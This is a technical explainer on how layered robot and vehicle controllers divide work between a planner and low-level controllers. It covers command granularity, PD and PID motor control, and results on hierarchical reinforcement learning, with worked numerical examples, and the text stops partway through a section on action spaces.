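# Choosing how detailed commands should be in layered control systems

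## How layered controllers divide the work

A layered control system is a controller split into levels that run at different speeds. The upper levels decide what a robot or vehicle should do over the coming seconds or minutes. Many times a second, the lower levels turn those decisions into motion commands and finally into motor voltages. Robot arms, walking robots, aircraft and self-driving cars commonly work this way.

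The *planner*, or high level, decides what should be done and issues commands. The *low-level controller* receives a command and produces motor signals, or commands for a still lower layer. A designer has to choose the planner's *command vocabulary*, the set of all commands it can issue. A car's planner could issue steering angles, a list of positions, or the words "turn right". The low-level controller has to supply whatever the command leaves out.

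Controllers are split into layers mostly for speed. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Hierarchical Control*, reject using a single reasoning engine between the sensors and the motors because it would be too slow. A robot about to hit a chair does not have time to reason about distant goals. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, make the same point with aircraft. Guidance takes a long time to compute a trajectory to the destination, so it issues commands slowly. Control keeps an unstable aircraft on that trajectory from moment to moment, so it has to run fast and can use only simple formulas.

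The layers also work from different descriptions of the machine. A planner usually relies on a simplified model, such as one that treats a walking robot as a moving point, because only a simplified model lets it look far ahead in the time available. The fast layer handles the real dynamics but does not look ahead. Matni and colleagues describe a typical three-layer stack, in which a decision layer picks goals, a trajectory layer computes a path to them, and a feedback layer tracks the path. In their running example, a small wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of a square area and then go to a corner. The decision layer divides the area into grid cells and has five commands: up, down, left, right and stay. The cells that lie wholly inside the circle cover less area than the circle does, so the planner aims at a smaller target than the task requires.

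Information has to travel upward too. Poole and Mackworth's worked example is a delivery robot that cannot stop and can only steer left, right or straight ahead. Its top layer holds a list of named places, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them down with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates, turns left whenever a touch sensor hits something, and reports whether the robot has arrived. Each layer stays simple because the middle one never receives place names and the top one never receives reports of obstacles. However, in the example's code, the top layer drops a place from its list after a timeout just as it does after an arrival, so a blocked delivery disappears from the plan even though every layer has worked as written.

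Engineers in the 1980s disagreed about how to divide a robot's controller. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recalls that the dominant view divided it into sensing, planning and execution. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided it by behaviour instead: level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and further levels build maps and make plans. A higher layer takes over by suppressing signals inside a lower one, which otherwise keeps running, so the robot still avoids objects when its upper layers produce nothing in time. Saridis kept a stricter chain of command, with organization, coordination and execution levels. *Analytic formulation of the principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence* (Saridis, 1989) treats it as the fundamental principle of such hierarchies that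 lower layers reason less and act more precisely. In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, Saridis applied this principle to a robot for building structures in space. The organization level composed abstract task plans with almost no knowledge of the surroundings, and the coordination level filled in the coordinates. Most of the systems that matter for the choice of commands resemble Saridis's more than Brooks's, because their upper layers instruct the lower ones instead of overriding them.

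### One right turn at six levels

Suppose a car turns right at a junction in five seconds, at about 4 metres per second. It covers 20 metres, of which roughly 13 lie on a quarter circle with a radius of 8 metres. A designer could have the planner describe this manoeuvre in at least six ways.

| Level of command | Example | Commands in five seconds | What remains for the layers below |
|---|---|---|---|
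| Sentence | "Turn right at the junction" | 1 | When to brake, whether the road is clear, which lane to enter |
| Meta-action (a short symbolic driving decision) | "Slow down", "turn right", "speed up" | about 3 | How hard to brake, how tight a curve to drive |
| Path with target speed | A curve through the junction at 4 m/s, renewed every second | about 5 | Where the car should be at each instant |
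| Waypoints (positions to reach, here with times attached) | A point every half second, 2 metres apart | about 10 | Steering and pedals between the points |
| Steering angle | Front wheels at 19 degrees, renewed 50 times a second | about 250 | The torque that holds the wheels there |
| Motor voltage | 4 volts on the steering motor, renewed 1,000 times a second | about 5,000 | Nothing |

The rates are round figures for illustration, and real cars differ. The bottom row has some support, as Matni and colleagues report that feedback loops on robot motors run at more than 1,000 cycles a second. The steering angle follows from geometry. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the tangent of the wheel angle is about 2.7/8, which gives 19 degrees.

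The counts measure how often the planner has to make a decision. A planner that works in voltages makes thousands of decisions for every one made by a planner that works in sentences. The counts do not measure how much information passes between the layers, since a single path can contain fifty points.

The planner's output occupies one row of the table, and the low-level controller handles everything below that row, whether it is one program or a stack of four. Moving the planner's output up a row therefore gives the low-level controller another decision to make, and it needs whatever sensor data that decision requires. For example, if a cyclist appears beside a car, a planner that issues waypoints can shift them, but if the planner issues only "turn right", the low-level controller needs its own way to detect the cyclist.

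A real robot shows a similar gap in rates. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jain, Iscen and Caluwaerts (2019) trained a two-level controller for Minitaur, a four-legged robot that had to follow a curved path. The low level produced new outputs every 6 milliseconds, and the high level issued a command every 0.6 to 4.2 seconds. Over five seconds, that is about 830 low-level outputs and between two and nine high-level commands. Only the high level received the robot's position and heading, while the low level received only tilt readings, the phase of the gait and the current command. Below both levels, a controller supplied with the robot drove the legs to the requested motor positions.

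### From a joint angle to a voltage

That bottom controller on Minitaur used proportional-derivative (PD) control, which is the usual way to carry out a command such as "move this joint to 0.6 radians". The law is

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{desired}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $\tau$ is the torque at the joint, $q$ the joint's present angle and $\dot{q}$ its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. The designer sets the two gains, $K_p$ and $K_d$.

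For example, a robot arm's controller might have $K_p$ = 100 newton-metres per radian and $K_d$ = 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The joint is at 0.5 radians, 0.1 radians short of its target, and is moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second. The spring term gives 100 × 0.1 = 10 newton-metres, the damping term subtracts 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the controller commands a torque of 7.5 newton-metres.

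The gearing comes next. Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction* explains that electric motors typically spin fast and deliver little torque. Robot builders therefore attach a gearhead, which divides the speed by the gear ratio and multiplies the torque by the same factor. With a ratio of 50, the motor has to supply 7.5/50 = 0.15 newton-metres while turning at 0.5 × 50 = 25 radians per second.

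Two equations then lead to the voltage. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, the documentation for a motor in the physics simulator MuJoCo, gives them as

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = K i, \qquad v = iR + K\omega$$

where $i$ is the current, $R$ the resistance of the windings, $\omega$ the speed of the motor and $K$ the motor constant. With $K$ = 0.1, the motor needs 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 amperes. Pushing that current through 1 ohm takes 1.5 volts. A turning motor also acts as a generator and produces a voltage that opposes the supply, here 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 volts. The driver circuit therefore has to apply 4 volts in total. This assumes perfect gears. Google DeepMind puts the efficiency of real gearboxes at 70 to 90%, which raises the answer to somewhere between 4.2 and 4.6 volts.

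A planner that issues joint angles doesn't compute the error, torque or voltage. Its command stays the same while the controller keeps changing the voltage. Ten milliseconds later, if the speed holds, the error has shrunk to 0.095 radians, the torque to 7 newton-metres and the voltage to 3.9. When the error reaches 0.025 radians, the spring and damping terms cancel, and the motor receives 2.5 volts, just enough to offset its own generated voltage. After that, the controller brakes.

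According to Matni and colleagues, simple linear feedback of this kind is the most common real-time controller on robots. That may seem odd, because the physics of a robot arm is far from linear. Their explanation is that the law runs very fast and responds only to the error, so it needs no model of the arm. (Their general version also tracks a moving target, by comparing the joint's speed with a desired speed, and adds a torque computed in advance.)

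PD control has a weakness under constant load. If gravity pulls on the joint with 5 newton-metres, the arm comes to rest where the spring term balances the pull, and that is 5/100 = 0.05 radians short of the target. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds a term for accumulated error:

$$\tau = K_p\,e - K_d\,\dot{q} + K_i \int e\,dt, \qquad e = q_{\text{desired}} - q$$

The integral keeps changing for as long as any error remains, so the arm can settle only when the integral term alone supplies the 5 newton-metres and the error is zero. But the integral also grows while an obstacle blocks the arm, and the arm may lurch when the obstacle goes away. Designers usually cap the integral for this reason. If they have a good model of the arm, they can instead compute the gravity torque and add it directly. Matni and colleagues prove that PD control with this addition brings the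 error to zero on a robot that has a motor for every joint.

Under any of these laws, the motor's maximum current limits the torque. If the motor in the example could take only 1 ampere, the joint would receive at most 5 newton-metres of the 7.5 requested, and the arm would fall behind. The difference between the commanded and actual motion is the *tracking error*. A planner designed on the assumption that every motion is carried out exactly as commanded will not allow for this error.

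### What a command fixes and how long it lasts

A command's *granularity* is how much of the motion it determines and how long it lasts. Fine commands determine small, short pieces of motion, and coarse commands determine larger, longer ones.

Commands differ first in their content. For robot arms, *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes motor torques or currents at the bottom, joint angles above them, and the hand's position and orientation above those. A torque command leaves nothing unspecified, a joint angle leaves the torque unspecified, and a hand position can also leave unspecified how the arm bends to get there.

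The second axis is the *execution horizon*, the time for which the low-level controller acts before the planner issues its next command. In the scheme that Matni and colleagues analyse, the planner updates at fixed intervals and its output stays constant in between. Each update moves the target suddenly, which makes the error jump, so they suggest a smooth reference between one target and the next. On Minitaur, the high level chose the duration along with the command, and it chose longer durations on straight stretches than in bends.

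It is easy to run the two axes together, since a torque usually lasts a millisecond and "turn right" usually lasts seconds. They can come apart. A planner could reconsider "turn right" ten times a second, which keeps the content coarse and the duration short. In the other direction, many robot controllers now predict an *action chunk*, a sequence of future low-level actions produced at once. Every action in the chunk may be as fine as a joint angle, and yet the robot may run a whole second of them before the controller uses a new camera image. (Feng and colleagues use "temporal abstraction" for a different matter, namely whether a command states a target outright or as a change from a reference state. The second kind is a *delta action*.)

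For commands that last several steps there is a standard formal definition. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a command an *option* and define it as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. If $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of single-step actions, then:

- $I \subseteq S$ is the initiation set, the states in which the option may start.
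- $\pi : S \times A \to [0,1]$ is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- $\beta : S^{+} \to [0,1]$ is the *termination condition*, the probability that the option ends on reaching a given state. ($S^{+}$ is $S$ plus a final state, for tasks that have an end.)

While an option runs, its policy picks an action, the world moves to a new state $s$, and the option ends there with probability $\beta(s)$. If it does not end, the policy picks again. When it ends, the planner chooses another option whose initiation set contains the current state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The option may start wherever a door is present, its policy is for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and it ends when the door is open. "Turn right" can be defined the same way. It may start on the approach to a junction, its policy controls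 steering and braking, and it ends when the car is lined up in the new road.

A single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step ($\beta$ = 1 everywhere), so a planner can mix fine and coarse commands using the same mathematics. Timeouts need a small extension, because the definition above lets termination depend only on the current state, which doesn't include how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow policies and termination conditions that depend on everything since the option began. The delivery robot's limit of 200 steps is one such termination condition.

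### How the layers learn

Each layer of the delivery robot is a few lines of handwritten code. Engineers increasingly train one or both layers instead, mostly using one of two methods.

In *reinforcement learning* a program improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. Sutton and colleagues use the standard formal setting, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Planning" has a narrower sense in this literature. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) reserves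 the term for algorithms that search ahead with a model of the environment and keep only a local solution. The planner in a layered controller may instead be a trained network that maps each observation straight to a command.

*Imitation learning* replaces the reward with examples. A person or another expert performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the recordings pair each observation with the action taken. In the simplest version that Feng and colleagues test, training reduces the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's. The command vocabulary directly determines what the network has to predict.

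Many recent planners are built on a *vision-language model* (VLM), a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text. Given a camera image and a question, a VLM can answer "slow down, a pedestrian is crossing", so it can issue meta-actions or sentences with few added components, but it has no built-in way to move anything. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) also outputs robot or vehicle motion, such as a chunk of joint angles. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0, which Feng and colleagues include in their experiments. Some systems place a VLM above a VLA, and the command is the sentence the VLM sends to the VLA.

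### What depends on the choice

The number of decisions in a task affects how fast a planner can learn it. A planner that must pick 5,000 voltages to turn a corner can go wrong in far more ways than one that picks three meta-actions, but using meta-actions only helps if a low-level controller can already carry them out.

Coarse commands also tend to be easier for people to read. An engineer or accident investigator can follow a log of commands like "slow down, turn right, speed up" more easily than a list of 5,000 voltages. But coarse commands are not always readable. Jain and colleagues list interpretable high-level decisions among the advantages of hierarchy, but their high-level controller sent short vectors of numbers whose meaning emerged during training. To find out what the vectors meant, they ran the low-level controller on many different ones and plotted where the robot walked. Even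 commands in plain words help explain a vehicle's motion only if the vehicle acts on them.

That last condition can fail, because the low-level controller may fill in details that the planner leaves out differently from what the planner's designer intended. A voltage command leaves no details to fill in, but a controller that receives "turn right" may cut the corner or enter the wrong lane. It may also go straight on if it learned from recordings in which cars nearly always did so at that junction.

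## How command granularity changes the amount of learning needed

Before building either layer, a designer can roughly estimate how much training a command vocabulary will save. This training is measured by *sample complexity*, the amount of experience a learner needs to come within a set distance of the best policy. Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal worked it out for two-level learners in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Wibault, Goldie and colleagues restate the result as two short formulas in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

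### Estimating the saving in advance

The formulas apply to a robot that must learn to reach any goal in a set, such as any shelf in a warehouse. A *flat* learner has a single level that picks every low-level action itself. The experience it needs is

$$N_{\text{flat}} \propto \frac{|S|\,|G|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|G|$ the number of goals and $|A|$ the number of actions available at each step. Their product counts the combinations the learner may have to try. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the best possible return that the designer will accept, and halving it quadruples the cost. The discount $\gamma$ sets how far ahead rewards still matter, which is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\gamma$ = 0.99. This horizon enters as a cube, so a learner that must look twice as far ahead needs eight times the experience.

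For a planner with a low-level controller below it, the formula has two terms:

$$N_{\text{two-level}} \propto \frac{|S|\,|G|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|\,|\Omega|\,|A|\,n^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of commands in the vocabulary and $n$ is the number of steps each one lasts. The first term is the planner's share. The planner chooses among commands instead of actions, and since $n$ steps pass between its decisions, the discount from one decision to the next is $\gamma^n$. The second term is the low-level controller's share. The controller has to learn every command from every state, over a horizon of $n$ steps, but its task doesn't depend on the final goal, so the term doesn't contain $|G|$.

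Suppose $\gamma$ = 0.99 and there are ten actions, 100 goals and ten commands that each last ten steps. The number of states and $\varepsilon^2$ appear in every term, so they cancel in the comparison. The flat learner's term is 100 × 10 / 0.01³, or 1 billion. For the planner, 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, which gives 100 × 10 / 0.0956³, or 1.14 million. The low-level controller adds 10 × 10 × 10³, or 100,000. The two-level learner therefore needs about 800 times less experience. Almost all of the saving comes from the planner's horizon, which shrinks from about 100 steps to about ten decisions.

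The planner in this example has only ten commands to choose from for each ten-step stretch, although ten actions allow ten billion sequences of that length. If every sequence were a command, $|\Omega|$ would be 10¹⁰, both terms would grow a billionfold, and the two-level learner would need about 1.2 million times *more* experience than the flat one. With the other numbers unchanged, the saving disappears at roughly 8,000 commands.

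Longer commands move work from the planner to the low-level controller. With ten commands throughout, the formulas give these costs:

| Steps per command | Planner's share (millions) | Low-level share (millions) | Saving over the flat learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | None |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 800-fold |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1,400-fold |
| 50 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 80-fold |
| 100 | 0.004 | 100 | 10-fold |

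If a trained low-level controller already exists, its share is zero, and the planner's cost keeps falling as commands get longer.

Designers can keep the set of commands small by defining commands relative to the robot. "Go to the corner ahead" works at every corner, while "go to corner A" and "go to corner B" each need their own training. Wibault and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to navigate a large maze from a fixed set of recordings. Their method gave the same command to situations that call for similar actions, and it succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 22% for the best two-level method without this grouping and 1% for a single-level method.

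### What the estimate leaves out

The factor of 800 is a rough guide, because the formulas are proportionalities and the unknown constants in front of the terms need not be equal. The formulas also describe bad cases. According to *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024), Robert and colleagues adapted a lower bound, which gives the performance of the best algorithm on the worst possible problem. In most real tasks, neighbouring states behave alike, and a neural network can exploit that. The formula also requires a finite number of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have.

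Drappo and colleagues offer a second estimate, based on *regret*, the total reward a learner loses during training compared with acting optimally from the start. They divide the regret of a two-level learner by the lowest regret that any flat learner can guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the ratio is at most

$$C^L\sqrt{\frac{|\Omega|\,d}{|A|\,H}} + C^H\sqrt{|\Omega|\,\alpha^3}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ the average number of commands per episode and $\alpha$ the length of the longest command as a fraction of the episode. The coefficients $C^L$ and $C^H$ are at least 1. They grow when the policies tried during training rarely visit situations that the best policy visits often.

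With ten actions, ten commands of ten steps each and episodes of 1,000 steps, the two square roots are 0.316 and 0.003. If both coefficients equal 1, the two-level learner has about a third of the regret. Average regret per episode is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so the two-level learner needs about a tenth of the episodes to reach the same average. This tenfold saving is far smaller than 800-fold.

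Most of the gap comes from how the two analyses count reward. The first formula in effect limits the reward for one decision to the same range at both levels, which is reasonable if the robot earns a reward only on reaching the goal. If it can earn reward at every step, a ten-step command can collect nearly ten times as much as a single action. The experience needed grows with the square of that range, so the 800-fold saving shrinks to about tenfold. For such a task, a designer should probably expect the tenfold saving, or less if the coefficients are large.

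### When the best behaviour has no command

Neither estimate accounts for behaviour that the command vocabulary cannot express. Suppose a car's planner can issue only "keep lane", "change lane" and "stop", and the low-level controller holds the car in the middle of its lane. However long the planner trains, the car can never move half a metre to the left to pass a cyclist. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives conditions that limit such losses.

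Their planner works from a simplified model. A function sorts the machine's states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building. For each command, the model predicts which block the robot will enter next and how much reward it will collect on the way. A command is $(\alpha, \beta)$-*realizable* if some low-level policy satisfies two inequalities from every state $s$ in which the robot can enter the current block:

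$$(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(\tilde V - V(s)\bigr) \le \alpha, \qquad \tilde h(b) - h(b \mid s) \le \beta \quad \text{for every other block } b$$

$\tilde V$ is the reward that the model predicts within the block, and $V(s)$ is what the policy actually collects after entering at $s$. Likewise, $\tilde h(b)$ and $h(b \mid s)$ are the predicted and actual discounted probabilities of leaving for block $b$. They fall if the exit becomes less likely or takes longer to reach. The model may be too pessimistic by any amount, but it may be too optimistic only by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the command length in the regret formula or an option's termination condition.)

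The inequalities are hard to satisfy from every entry state. In one example from Cipollone and colleagues, the robot can enter a block either 11 or 21 steps from the exit. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, and leaving out a constant factor, the discounted probability of leaving is 0.57 from the first state and 0.34 from the second. A model that predicts 0.6 for both is nearly right for the first but much too high for the second. The designer could split the block in two, but the model would then be finer and the planner would have more to learn.

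If all commands are realizable, the return predicted by the planner's model exceeds the return the robot achieves by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta\,|\bar S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of blocks and $\bar\gamma$ the planner's discount. The number of low-level states doesn't appear, so the bound also holds for machines with continuous states. It is loose, though. Take $\gamma$ = 0.95, $\bar\gamma$ = 0.9, three blocks and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so that no policy can earn more than 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, $\beta$ has to be below about 0.00008 even if $\alpha$ is zero. A model of a real robot is unlikely to be that accurate, and the conditions are probably more useful to a designer than the number.

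A model could satisfy both inequalities by predicting only poor results. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require that, for every policy the low level could run in a block, the planner has a command whose predicted results are at least as good. A vocabulary with no command for a useful manoeuvre fails this second requirement. When both requirements hold, the policy that looks best in the planner's model is also close to the best on the real machine, within the same bound.

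The analysis also shows that coarse commands can shorten the planner's horizon only when crossing a block takes several steps and rewards are sparse. If some low-level policy can leave a block in one step, or can collect the full reward at every step inside it, the planner's discount has to equal the low level's, so the horizon stays as long as before.

### How much of the benefit comes from exploration

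All of these analyses credit coarse commands with making decisions easier to learn. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found a different main reason that hierarchy helps. Its experiments used four simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside or push a block to a target. The main two-level learner was HIRO, whose planner issued a target position relative to the robot every ten steps and whose low-level controller earned reward for being close to that target. Over 10 million training steps, HIRO performed well, while flat learners hardly progressed.

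The researchers then tested possible sources of HIRO's advantages separately. They varied the number of steps over which the planner's training added up rewards. Any number above one worked, and larger numbers brought no consistent gain. They also varied how long the robot followed each command while collecting experience. Longer commands tended to help on three of the four tasks, but even one-step commands did better than flat learning.

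The most informative test trained a flat "shadow" learner alongside HIRO. The shadow learner drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. When its training added up rewards over several steps, with three working best, it matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor. If coarse commands made the learning itself easier, it should have lagged behind even with good data. A flat learner that used multi-step rewards but collected all of its own data failed, so the data made the difference.

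Finally, Nachum and colleagues built flat learners that explored in a way closer to HIRO's. *Explore & Exploit* switched at random between a policy trained on the task and one trained to walk to random positions, running each for several steps at a time. *Switching Ensemble* did the same with five policies, all trained on the task. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that better exploration accounted for most of the benefit of hierarchy in their experiments, though they gave no percentage.

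A robot that moves at random typically gets farther from its starting point if it keeps to each choice for longer. If it picks a new direction at every step, it is typically about 32 step lengths away after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, the typical distance is 100. The type of command also matters, because random joint torques mostly make a robot twitch, while random target positions make it walk. A designer can therefore test a proposed set of commands by issuing them at random and looking at where the robot ends up.

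Later experiments support part of this conclusion. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues) tested Switching Ensemble and a version of HIRO on seven tasks for a simulated two-legged robot, such as jumping hurdles and climbing stairs. Among the methods without pretraining, Switching Ensemble had the highest average score on three tasks, but most of its runs never earned a positive return. HIRO made no meaningful progress on any task. On four of them it visited more states than a flat learner but earned no more reward, so wide exploration was not enough.

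Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, removed exploration by training every method on the same fixed recordings for 11 simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The two flat methods succeeded in 29% and 32% of attempts on average, and the two-level methods in 20% to 54%. In a large maze with a humanoid robot, the flat methods reached at most 1% and the best two-level method 90%. But on a small button puzzle, one flat method reached 100% and the two-level methods at most 85%.

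No method did any exploration in the maze, so exploration cannot explain the gap there. But the study does not contradict the shadow experiment, in which the flat learner could also practise and correct its own mistakes. Together, these results suggest that coarse commands help with exploration when a robot learns by trial and error, and have a separate benefit on long tasks when it learns only from recordings. The second benefit may come partly from each level using only the information it needs. In a maze with a four-legged robot, Wibault and colleagues found that slowly changing quantities accounted for 88% of the variation in the planner's value estimates, while fast-changing ones accounted for 59% of the variation in the low-level controller's output.

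The same study measured how success changes when commands carry too little or too much detail. The method learns its commands by compressing pairs of states, the current one and the one reached some steps later. Normally the training of both levels shapes the compression. When only the planner's training shaped it, success at moving two cubes fell from 70% to 47%, while success in the four-legged robot's maze barely changed, at 69%. The researchers suspect that the commands had lost details the gripper needed. When only the low level's training shaped the compression, success with the cubes was unaffected, but success in the maze fell from 68% to 38%. In the maze, the commands distinguished between behaviours that the planner could have treated as the same.

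### Commands that change meaning during training

When both levels learn at once, the effects of the planner's commands keep changing, a difficulty that flat learning lacks. Early in training, a walking robot may fall over whenever the planner issues "two metres forward", so the planner learns to avoid that command. Later the low-level controller learns to walk, but the planner's stored experience still connects the command with falling. The low-level controller has a related problem, since it practises only the commands that the planner currently issues.

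*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu, Lee and Levine, 2018) describes HIRO, a method that deals with this by relabelling old experience. Before the planner learns from an old record, HIRO looks for the command that would make the current low-level controller most likely to take the recorded actions, and replaces the original command with it. If the planner had asked for two metres forward and the robot had shuffled half a metre to the left, the new label might be "half a metre left". The record then describes roughly what the new command would make the robot do now.

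Wibault and colleagues avoid the problem differently. They train the levels separately on recordings and derive each command from the state the robot reached some steps later, so the label does not depend on the low-level controller's skill. However, the planner will overrate commands that succeeded by luck. For example, if a recorded car crossed a junction safely because another driver happened to brake, the label is "cross the junction" and the outcome looks good. The researchers acknowledge this bias and note that all methods that label commands in hindsight share it.

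Another remedy is to train the levels in turn. The algorithm of Drappo and colleagues freezes the low-level controller while the planner learns, then freezes the planner while the low-level controller learns, and doubles the length of the phases each time. This gives the level that is learning a fixed problem within each phase. The method's guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the best way to carry out a command on its own is also the best way to carry it out as part of the whole task. This holds for their example of a taxi's route between two points, but not for a car that takes one bend as fast as possible and so enters the next one too fast.

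In theory, alternating many times between learning the low level and learning the planner is better than learning the low level completely and then the planner. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli analysed the simpler schedule in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* (2023), a year before they analysed the alternating one. Their bound on the simpler schedule's regret grows with $K^{2/3}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, while the bound for the alternating schedule grows with $\sqrt{K}$. Over a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, the bounds would be 10,000 and 1,000.

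The levels can also learn in parallel if the low-level dynamics are suitable. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) give two conditions under which the experience their parallel algorithm needs grows only polynomially with problem size. For tasks with a goal and sparse rewards, they prove an upper bound on this experience that is strictly lower than the flat version's. This supports the idea that hierarchy reduces the experience needed on such tasks, although comparing upper bounds doesn't show how much either learner will need in practice.

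### Narrow and general pretrained skills

The simplest way to stop commands from changing meaning is to train the low-level controller first and then keep it fixed. Engineers call the resulting behaviours *pretrained skills*. The designer then has to decide, before knowing all the tasks, how much control the skills give the planner. A skill that accepts only "move forward this far" leaves the planner few choices, which speeds up learning if the task is to run, but the planner cannot use it to kick a ball. A skill that accepts targets for every part of the body can do both, but the planner has far more to learn.

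Gehring and colleagues measured this trade-off on their two-legged robot. The planner could command any combination of five features: forward position, height, the tilt of the torso and the position of each foot. That makes 31 possible command vocabularies. The low-level controller learned all of them in an empty environment without task rewards, and the researchers then trained planners that used one vocabulary each. No vocabulary was best on every task. Commands for the torso alone worked on most tasks but did poorly at jumping gaps and shooting a ball at a goal, and the ball task needed control of the feet. The vocabulary with all five features made some progress on every task, but narrower ones usually beat it.

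The researchers also added a third layer, which chooses the vocabulary during the task. On stairs, for example, it used torso commands on the way up and controlled the right foot on the way down. The average scores after 7.5 million training steps were:

| Task | Flat learner | All five features | Best fixed vocabulary for the task | Vocabulary chosen during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducking under bars | −0.1 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
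| Stairs | 5.0 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Shooting a ball | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 867 | 790 | 868 | 876 |

Finding the best fixed vocabulary for each task required training planners with all 31 vocabularies, while the third layer chose among them as it learned. The third layer performed modestly better than the general vocabulary on most tasks, and some of the differences were within the variation between runs. The gap between the flat learner and any of the pretrained systems was much larger, except on the pole task.

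The pole task fits the analysis by Cipollone and colleagues, in which coarse commands shorten the horizon only when rewards are sparse. The robot earned a reward at every step until the pole fell, and it had to react so quickly that the researchers ran all the layers at the same rate. A flat learner did about as well on this task as the best hierarchy.

The scores also don't include the time spent on pretraining. It took about three days on two graphics processors, compared with two days on one processor to train a planner for 5 million steps on a single task. A designer with only one task would have to count all the pretraining time against the learning it saves, but the robot needs pretraining only once and can reuse its skills on every later task.

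## Choosing the quantity a motor controller is told to reach

At the bottom of a robot's control stack, commands are physical quantities. A neural network acts as the planner and typically issues a command 10 to 60 times a second. A fixed formula, the low-level controller, turns each command into joint torques, usually at a higher rate. The network can command torques, joint velocities, joint positions, the pose of the robot's hand, or a hand pose together with a stiffness. Roboticists call this choice the *action space*. Every option ultimately produces torques, so the options differ mainly in how much physics the network has to learn and which motions it can still command.

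### What the controller computes for each command

If the network commands torques, the controller applies each one until the next arrives. The network can request any motion the motors can produce, and it can limit the force of a collision directly. But it has to learn everything else, starting with how to hold the arm up. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019) found that a simulated arm learned none of their three tasks from torque commands while gravity was on, so they switched gravity off or added a formula to cancel it. Nothing corrects the motion between commands either, which is especially risky for a leg in mid-air, because it has so little inertia that its motion can diverge (*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

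A joint velocity command goes through the formula

$$\tau = K_v\,(\dot q_{\text{desired}} - \dot q)$$

which damps the joint and spares the network much of the work of smoothing its motion. The formula contains no position. If someone pushes the arm aside, the controller resists the movement but doesn't bring the arm back, and the network has to correct the displacement itself. When an obstacle stops the joint, $\dot q$ is zero and the torque stays at $K_v\,\dot q_{\text{desired}}$, so the velocity command becomes a steady push.

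Joint position commands normally go through the PD law, which holds the joint near its target without help from the network. The network may seem to lose control of the force, but it can get most of it back by placing the target beyond the point it wants the joint to reach. Solving the PD law for the target gives

$$q_{\text{desired}} = q + \frac{\tau + K_d\,\dot q}{K_p}$$

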